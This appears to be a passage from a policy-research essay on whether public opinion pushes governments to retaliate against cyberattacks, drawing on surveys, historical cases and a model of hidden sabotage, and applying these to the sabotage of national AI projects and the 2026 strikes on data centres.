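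The researchers also estimated how the weapon's effect on approval changed with the number of deaths. The table shows how much higher approval was for a cyber strike than for a conventional strike that killed the same number of people.

| Deaths caused by the strike | Extra approval for a cyber strike (points) |
|---|---|
| "Some" | 0.165 |
| "Many" | 0.007 |
| "A massive amount" | 0.012 |

Nearly all of the advantage of cyber strikes came from those that killed the fewest people. The decline in this advantage as deaths increased just misses statistical significance, but it fits the finding by Shandler, Gross and Canetti. Fear of retaliation did not seem to explain why respondents favoured cyber strikes. About 87% thought China would respond to a conventional strike with a significant counterattack, but the weapons they disliked most did not seem much riskier to them.

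Nobody had attacked the United States in this scenario, and Allison and colleagues acknowledge that people might care more about effectiveness after an attack on American territory. A cyber response may therefore be an easy way for a leader to satisfy the public after a hack that killed nobody, but it is much less certain to do so after an attack that killed hundreds.

### What Americans told pollsters after real attacks

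The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans about responses to cyberattacks in July 2021. Two months earlier, a cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline had halted much of the East Coast's gasoline transport. A week after that attack, 85% of Americans had heard of it, according to YouGov. The table gives the Council's results, from Leffel's *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response*.

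| Response to a cyberattack | Support |
|---|---|
| Sanctions on countries that have launched cyberattacks | 85% |
| Cyberattacks on the other country's government computer systems | 59% |
| Airstrikes against the other country's military | 41% |
| Cyberattacks on the other country's civilian infrastructure | 35% |

Leffel interprets these figures as support for replying in kind but not for starting a conventional war. But slightly more people supported bombing military targets than hacking civilian ones, which suggests that the target can matter at least as much as the weapon. A president who hacked a foreign power grid to avoid bombing a military target might be choosing the less popular option.

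The Chicago Council let people support several responses, so the 41% of Americans who supported airstrikes did not necessarily think they were the best one. The four percentages add up to 220, so the average person supported just over two responses. The SolarWinds poll reported by The National Interest asked people which response they would "most prefer". About a fifth chose a physical attack on Russia, roughly half the Chicago Council's figure for airstrikes. The question format probably explains part of the difference, but the attacks also differed. SolarWinds was espionage by a nuclear power, while the Chicago Council's questions did not specify the attacker or the damage.

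Republicans supported every response in the Chicago Council survey more than Democrats did, by 8 points for sanctions and 13 points for airstrikes. Kreps and Das had found no such gap on airstrikes, but they had named Russia as the suspect. When pollsters do not name the attacker, respondents may imagine different ones.

Americans were much less keen on hacking Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. In a YouGov survey that ended on 3 May 2022, 38% thought launching cyberattacks on Russia was a good idea, 33% thought it was a bad one and 29% were unsure, while 62% supported sending weapons to Ukraine. Leffel suggests that Americans saw cyberattacks as a significant escalation, comparable to sending soldiers to Ukraine in non-combat roles. Russia had not attacked the United States, so Americans may have felt that hacking it would draw their country into the war.

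The SolarWinds poll took place before Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021. Biden had already promised to impose "substantial costs" on those responsible. On 15 April 2021 he signed an executive order imposing economic sanctions on Russia, partly in response to the hack. Sanctions were one of the two most popular responses in the poll, so the decision was consistent with public opinion.

Public pressure may have contributed to the sanctions. In the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5* (2021), the analyst Simon Handler wrote that publicity and political pressure to show resolve played a considerable part. Several members of Congress had publicly compared the hack to an attack. But the government also had reason to be moderate. Jenny Jun, another analyst, pointed out that the United States carries out similar espionage, so a harsh response would have given other countries a justification for responding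 harshly to American operations.

The public also may not have seen the whole response. Emma Schroeder, writing in the same article, thought quieter, more targeted measures had probably accompanied the sanctions. If so, the government may have given both halves of a divided public roughly what they wanted, although one half was not told.

### The record of restraint

Governments have rarely used physical force in response to cyberattacks. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) wrote that no state had done so after a cyberattack by another state. Their examples of serious attacks include Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that damaged Iran's nuclear programme; North Korea's attack on Sony; Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid; and Russia's NotPetya malware, which caused damage around the world. Known responses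 to even the most provocative incidents were mild, although governments may have kept other responses secret.

States have also used cyber operations to answer physical attacks. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone after attacks on oil tankers that the United States blamed on Iran. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because he was concerned they might kill about 150 people. He allowed a cyber operation instead, which, according to Handler, targeted a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to find tankers. Iran did not respond violently. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano give a similar Russian example in their 2019 paper for the Atlantic Council. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia made economic threats and launched attacks that overloaded Turkish websites, but it did not respond with military force.

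These cases fit Shandler's argument that leaders can use cyber operations to avoid a conventional response, but they do not show that public opinion led leaders to do so. According to Healey and Jervis, Trump was worried about escalation, and he might have chosen the same operation even if the public had never heard of the drone.

Restraint has also been common in recent conflicts in the Middle East. The Lieber Institute's *Firewalls and Fault Lines* describes a persistent, low-intensity cyber conflict in which attacks seldom provoke overt military responses. In 2026, hackers attacked Gulf institutions during a regional conflict. Most of these attacks were unsophisticated and caused limited disruption, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cyber Attacks Hit Gulf Institutions as Regional Conflict Moves Online*. One researcher said that anyone could rent the tools to overload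 websites for $100 a month. Governments have little reason to answer such cheap, minor attacks with military force, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow a destructive attack.

The best-known exception is an Israeli airstrike in May 2019. Israel said it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and bombed the building where the hackers worked. A report that Gil Baram quotes in *The 5×5* described this as the first time a country had responded to a cyberattack with immediate military force during an active conflict. The United States had earlier used airstrikes against hackers working for Islamic State.

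Both cases took place during wars. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so bombing one more building did not cross a new threshold, and Handler notes that escalation was a relatively minor concern. Hamas was also far weaker than Israel. According to Healey and Jervis, Israel gave a warning and the building was empty when the bombs hit. The strike shows that a government can be willing to answer hacking with bombs, but it is weak evidence that a state would do this to another state in peacetime.

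Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have mostly calmed disputes so far. They call this stability "situational" because it may depend on the relatively peaceful conditions since the end of the Cold War. In a severe crisis, a cyber operation might look like preparation for war, and leaders would have less time to find out whether it was.

Healey and Jervis also argue that cyber conflict has been intensifying, which makes it more likely that an attack will eventually start a crisis. The US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. They argue that the growing number of devices online doesn't fully explain the increase in attacks, because attackers also began to take greater risks with old techniques. Foreign hackers broke into the Obama and McCain campaigns in 2008, but only to collect intelligence. In 2016, Russia tried to influence the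 election by releasing emails it had stolen.

Fischerkeller raises a related problem with the best-known dataset of cyber disputes between rival states. Political scientists usually define a crisis as a situation in which leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. By this definition, none of the disputes in the dataset included a crisis, while 23% of those in a comparable dataset of military disputes did. The finding that cyberattacks have not led to war therefore comes entirely from disputes that did not include a crisis.

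Most evidence about crises comes from wargames, where uncertainty about cyber operations has tended to make players cautious, as Schneider said in the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*.

### Why the record cannot isolate public opinion

Public opinion is only one of several explanations for this restraint. Healey and Jervis cite Kreps and Schneider's firebreak, but also the view that governments treat most hacking as espionage, which all governments carry out and do not answer with force. Other researchers argue that rivals have tacitly agreed to avoid attacks serious enough to start a war, or that few military responses are suitable for a hack. Any of the last three could keep a government from bombing another country even if most voters wanted it to.

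The record also contains only attacks that states chose to carry out. A government that expects an attack to provoke a war will usually not order it. The table gives an invented example of a government that has considered 100 cyberattacks.

| Type of attack | Considered | Share that would provoke an airstrike | Carried out | Airstrikes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 70 | 0% | 70 | 0 |
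| Temporary disruption | 20 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Many deaths | 10 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

A historian would find one airstrike in response to 90 attacks, a rate of about 1%. But the attacker never carried out the ten deadly attacks, which were the most likely to provoke an airstrike. If it took the 1% rate as reassurance and carried them out, it should expect about six airstrikes.

Public anger could be one reason the attacker held back. Suppose voters in the target country became much more willing to support airstrikes, and the attacker noticed and stopped its disruptive attacks as well. The record would then contain no airstrikes. A researcher comparing opinion with government behaviour would see more public support for force and less use of it, and might conclude that leaders ignore the public, even though public opinion had deterred the attacker.

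Governments also choose which attacks to reveal. Baram argues that the decision to retaliate may depend considerably on whether the public knows about the attack. A government that does not want to respond can keep an attack secret to avoid public pressure, while one that has already decided on sanctions can publish the evidence to build support for them. Attacks that become public would then draw more retaliation than secret ones even if public opinion had no effect on the decision.

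Secret retaliation creates the opposite error. If a government hacks the attacker in return without telling anyone, the case will look like restraint. Leaving out deadly attacks and secret replies makes governments seem more restrained than they are, while leaving out secret attacks makes them seem less restrained. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so researchers cannot simply correct for them.

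Leaders also shape the opinions that polls measure. After the SolarWinds hack, Trump said everything was "under control", while Biden promised a firm response. If most voters had then favoured sanctions, a researcher could not easily tell whether Biden had followed them or persuaded them. The Knesset experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided what politicians learned about public opinion.

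Researchers could better judge whether public pressure leads governments to retaliate by comparing attacks that became public against the government's wishes with similar attacks that stayed secret for years. A security company or a journalist sometimes exposes an intrusion before the government has decided how to respond. If governments retaliated more often after these disclosures than after the secret attacks, public pressure would be a likely reason. Researchers would need access to classified files to find the secret attacks and any secret replies, so this comparison may not be possible until long after the events.

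## Sabotage of a national AI project

Strategists who write about artificial intelligence have begun to expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one country seemed close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would fear for their survival and disable the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

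The escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, and physical attacks on the same targets to broader hostilities. The paper argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that states should get better at disabling AI projects by hacking. It says some cyberattacks leave few signs of intrusion and can disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout", which is a prediction about how the victim will respond.

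### The dispute over retaliation

Critics have mostly asked whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence relies on a reliable second strike and a known attacker, and that sabotage offers neither. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because states would disable a project when it began to threaten them, without waiting to be attacked. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a country even if nobody can trace the saboteur.

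Both answers concern the saboteur's threat and leave open whether the country that lost its project would retaliate. If it would, sabotage becomes riskier for the saboteur and the threat to carry it out less believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this danger of military escalation and adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

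*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is a RAND Corporation assessment of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and expect norms to change until states can easily justify sabotage at home and abroad. The attacker's citizens may well accept such a justification, but the victim's citizens are less likely to, since Leal and Musgrave found that the reason for a cyberattack made little difference to the response Americans wanted.

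No published survey experiment or poll appears to have measured how people would respond to an attack on an AI company, a data centre or a chip plant. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* surveyed more than 3,200 American adults and included an experiment, but it tested which investments would win their support for new data centres. Any claim about public reactions to AI sabotage must therefore be inferred from studies of attacks on other targets.

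### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Several states have attacked data centres, all with physical weapons and during wars already under way. The table combines reports from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) and Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
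| Early in the year | Iran | Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain |
| September | Russia | Several Ukrainian data centres |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre in Sasovo |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre in Kaluga |
| 10 October | Russia | Data centre in Odesa and a bank facility in Kyiv |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex data centre in Vladimir |
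| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank data centre in Balakovo |
| 18 October | Ukraine | Data centre in St Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte |

Iran launched its drones the day after the United States and Israel began striking it, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The United States was already at war, so its behaviour cannot show how it would have responded to the loss of the data centres alone.

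The Ukrainian strikes are the closest real case to an attack on a national AI project. Yandex and Sberbank are Russia's leading AI developers. According to the Reuters story in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, the three Yandex sites held all of the company's working supercomputers, and Russian state media had reported that Balakovo would host the country's largest supercomputer from 2027. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity.

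Both governments described their strikes as responses to the other's attacks. In Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), President Zelensky says Ukraine is responding in kind to Russian attacks, including those on data centres. A week later Putin said of the Ukrainians, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) interpreted this as saying that Russia was retaliating for the Yandex and Sberbank strikes, but Meduza thought it unclear whose attacks on data centres he meant. Russia hit the Odesa data centre two days after the first Yandex strike, but it had been hitting Ukrainian data centres for weeks and might have hit Odesa anyway.

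Putin mentioned data centres in passing, alongside energy facilities, and did not single out AI. The day before, he had said nothing about the strikes in the public part of a cybersecurity meeting, which the Kremlin denied the strikes had prompted. Sberbank said its services were running normally, and neither company had said by then whether it had lost any supercomputers. When a government plays down the damage to its AI industry, its public has less to be angry about.

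No poll of Russians about the Ukrainian drone strikes on Yandex's data centers appears to have been published. Meduza's *‘Alice is still chugging along’* (2026) collected hundreds of letters from readers who had lost access to taxis, maps, cloud files or money in Yandex's payment service. Meduza had asked about their work and daily lives, so the letters do not show whether Russians wanted revenge. Lithuania's prime minister wanted more strikes, to protect elections from Russian interference, according to *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026).

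### Sabotage that nobody discovers

In peacetime, the reaction to sabotage would depend heavily on what the victim found out. If it found out nothing, the public could not demand retaliation unless the sabotage later came to light.

Hidden sabotage can change what the victim does. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models this mathematically, inspired by Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Engineers there expected up to 10% of their centrifuges to fail in normal use. Perhaps more than 20% failed while the instruments showed nothing wrong, and Iran fired some of its nuclear scientists.

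In the model, one state threatens sanctions unless another abandons a programme. The target does not know its true chance of success, b, and sees only a signal of it. The signal equals b without sabotage and b/(1 + γ) with it, where γ measures how badly the sabotage distorts the signal. The target cannot see whether sabotage has happened. It believes with probability p that its rival is too poor at hacking for sabotage to be worthwhile.

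Suppose that sabotage halves the signal (γ = 1) and that sanctions would cost the target 30% of the value of success. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. Now suppose the chance of sabotage, p, is 50%. A signal of 20% could then mean a true chance of 20% without sabotage or 40% with it. These average 30%, so the target gives up at any signal below 20%. A sabotaged target therefore abandons programmes with a true chance of success of up to 40%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

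| Target's belief that its rival is a poor hacker (p) | Gives up below this true chance if sabotaged | Gives up below this true chance if not sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |

Sabotage works best on a target that does not expect it. As the target grows more suspicious, the benefit disappears. A rival that never hacks is then worse off than if hacking did not exist, because the target dismisses genuine bad news as possible sabotage.

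The model's formula doesn't account for the fact that a discouraging signal is itself evidence of sabotage, which should make the target more suspicious. If every true chance of success is equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the 40% in the example to 36%. Sabotage still makes the target give up more often, but the increase is smaller than the published formula implies.

AI development seems well suited to this kind of deception. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even without sabotage, which helps hide many cyberattacks. But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. In the model, that pushes p towards zero, where hidden sabotage no longer adds doubt. A developer who expects sabotage can blame it for every disappointing result.

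After Stuxnet became public, Iran began to suspect sabotage. It accused Israel of causing a fire at Natanz in 2020, and the Israeli defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was necessarily related to Israel. North Korea's leader reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage after a series of failed missile tests, although experts disagree about whether the United States had interfered. He also celebrated his missile scientists instead of firing them.

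The model leaves out physical damage, but a hidden attack that ruined months of work would delay the victim even if it caused no self-doubt. The model's results also depend on how much success is worth. If the harm from sanctions equaled 3% of the value of success instead of 30%, sabotage in the example would raise the point at which the target gives up from 3% to only 4%. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its future would probably carry on.

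The model does not include retaliation, which hidden sabotage could provoke in two ways. First, someone could discover the sabotage. Stuxnet's designers programmed it to delete itself in 2012, but a coding error let it spread outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it. Second, if everyone expects AI projects to be sabotaged, people could mistake an ordinary fire or a failed training run for an attack and demand punishment for a country that had done nothing.

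### A cyberattack of uncertain origin

Suppose a company discovers that someone has corrupted its work, but investigators cannot be sure who. Judging by the experiments, Americans would probably prefer sanctions or hacking back to bombing, because nobody has died and the attacker is in doubt. The evidence for this is fairly good, since Hedgecock and Sukin and others found with different designs that doubt about the attacker lowers support for retaliation, but it comes from attacks on other kinds of target.

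There may be less doubt about who is responsible after an attack on an AI project, because few states have both the motive and the ability. In a hypothetical case where the technical evidence fits four states equally well, each is 25% likely to be guilty if all four had the same reason to attack. If one of them seems seven times as likely as each of the others to want the project stopped, it is 70% likely to be guilty, which is above Jardine, Porter and Shandler's threshold of about 60%.

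Hendrycks and Khoja's argument implies that more countries would be suspects. They write that even allies would be gravely concerned if a country let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, because the country might lose control of those successors. They also expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to consider desperate measures. If every state has a motive, no one can identify the culprit from motive alone. Americans would probably still suspect China first, and they are slower to believe that an ally has done wrong.

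The victim would probably be a private company. The type of target made little difference in Leal and Musgrave's experiment, so private ownership alone should not reduce support for retaliation much. It may have more effect on what the public learns, because a company that has lost a year's work has reasons to hide the loss from its investors and competitors.

### A physical attack that the attacker denies

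Public support for retaliation is harder to predict after a physical attack that the suspect denies, such as an unexplained explosion at a data centre. It would not be reduced in the way it is for cyberattacks, but doubt about who was responsible would still lower it. A denial might lower it further, as it did in the tanker experiments when the evidence was weak, but denials had no clear effect when the suspect was Russia. Denying the attack would therefore probably help a powerful rival only a little, if at all.

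Domestic opponents of AI would add to the uncertainty. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "no data centers", according to The Soufan Center (2026). After such violence, Americans could plausibly blame an explosion on domestic extremists. The vignettes about denied attacks did not include the possibility of a domestic culprit.

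Iran responded to suspected sabotage in a way that the surveys did not include as an option. After a blackout at Natanz in 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Foreign Minister Javad Zarif promised that Israel would get its answer "in more nuclear advancements". He said Iran could now fill the plant with centrifuges several times as powerful. A government whose AI project was sabotaged could likewise promise to rebuild it on a larger scale. This might satisfy national pride without an attack on anyone, but it would also give the saboteur a reason to strike again.

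### An acknowledged strike that kills staff

Most of the reasons for restraint identified in the experiments would not apply if an attacker killed employees in a missile strike and claimed responsibility. There is strong evidence that the public would demand force, stronger than the evidence for a denied attack or an uncertain hack. It is much less clear how many people would want force, because the 55% who supported airstrikes in Kreps and Schneider's experiment had read about a conventional attack that killed thousands. Even a few deaths should raise support, because Leal and Musgrave found no sharp line between minor and severe attacks.

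The nationality of the dead may also matter. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a large share of the researchers in an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals, and many American companies build data centres abroad. In Gomez and Winger's experiment, allied deaths had no significant effect on support for retaliation. A strike on an American-owned site in the Gulf that killed local staff might therefore provoke less anger in the United States than the same strike in Texas.

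Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote places so that attacks on them don't endanger cities. If deaths drive public demands for retaliation, remote sites should also reduce those demands. But weaker demands would make an attack less risky for the attacker, and so perhaps more tempting.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives as a reason to doubt that either would start a preventive war over AI. Fear of nuclear war would probably reduce the public's demand for force but not eliminate it, since about a third of the Americans in Kreps and Das's experiment supported airstrikes on Russia, another nuclear power.

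In June 2025, Israel and the United States openly bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Israel's first strikes began a twelve-day war. Vićić and colleagues report that the bombs did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, but that Iran then moved facilities further underground, worked harder to rebuild and refused American terms for talks.

### How much Americans value AI

Demand for retaliation may depend on whether people see an AI project as a national achievement or a nuisance. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports even broader support for American leadership.

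Data centres are much less popular. In a June 2026 poll reported by Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 54% of voters thought new ones were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% thought building more was important for national security and competition with China. The polls do not necessarily conflict, since people can want their country to lead in AI and still object to a data centre near their home.

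Unease about AI also seems to weaken when a foreign rival is involved. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup finding that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when people imagined another country already working on them. A foreign attack would make that rivalry hard to ignore, so dislike of data centres would probably not soften the reaction much. But if AI became a partisan issue, some of its opponents might mind sabotage less, just as Americans minded election interference less when it helped their own party.

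Large financial losses can increase demands for retaliation, but only if people notice them. A half-trained AI model has no users, so nobody outside the company would miss it. The Yandex strikes disrupted everyday life because the same data centres ran taxis and payments. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. An attacker who did so would also avoid the disruption most likely to anger the public.

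### Whether the cyber discount would survive

Cyber sabotage may leave leaders room for restraint. Kreps and Schneider found a 13-point cyber discount, and Naval War College players left severe cyberattacks unanswered. A modest cyber reply may also satisfy voters. But 42% of Kreps and Schneider's respondents still supported airstrikes after the deadly cyberattack.

The other reading is that an attack on a project people considered vital would erase the discount. If national survival is at stake, people may care little whether the attacker used malware or a missile. In the nuclear crisis game, one team told junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons if a cyberattack disabled its command system. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would use nuclear force in response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither example measures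 public opinion. Leal and Musgrave's finding that the target mattered little counts against this reading, but they tested no target on which the country's survival might depend.

For the American public today, the first reading has better support. Few people have reason to think one data centre will decide their country's future, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that even policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But a rival would be most likely to attack once it believed superintelligence was close, and by then the victim's leaders and voters might believe it too. Polls taken before then may therefore understate the reaction.

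An experiment could test the second reading by describing a cyberattack or a missile strike on either an ordinary data centre or one that officials call essential to national survival. If the discount were 13 points for the ordinary data centre and zero for the essential one, researchers would need about 1,860 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as they would need to detect the 13-point discount itself.

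### Leaders with their own reasons

A leader might retaliate to regain a lead in AI, even without anger or public support. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival, and the rival's sabotage sets it back by nine months, leaving it three months behind. Setting the rival back by nine months in return would restore the original lead. The leader could order this retaliation in secret.

The saboteur's motive may also be unclear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot observe one another's AI projects well enough for the standoff to be stable. A victim may therefore not know whether the sabotage was meant to stop one dangerous project or to prepare for war. A leader who feared war might strike early, even if most voters wanted to wait for better evidence.

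A government may also have strategic reasons for restraint. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a country with superintelligence would probably fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, leaving potentially dozens to launch in return. Data centres are hard to defend, so a country with many of them has much to lose in an exchange of strikes. According to ABC News, Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russian law kept Russia's data in Russia. That may have made Ukraine more willing to trade attacks on data centres. The United States has far more AI infrastructure on its own soil than Ukraine does, and an American president might hold back to protect it.
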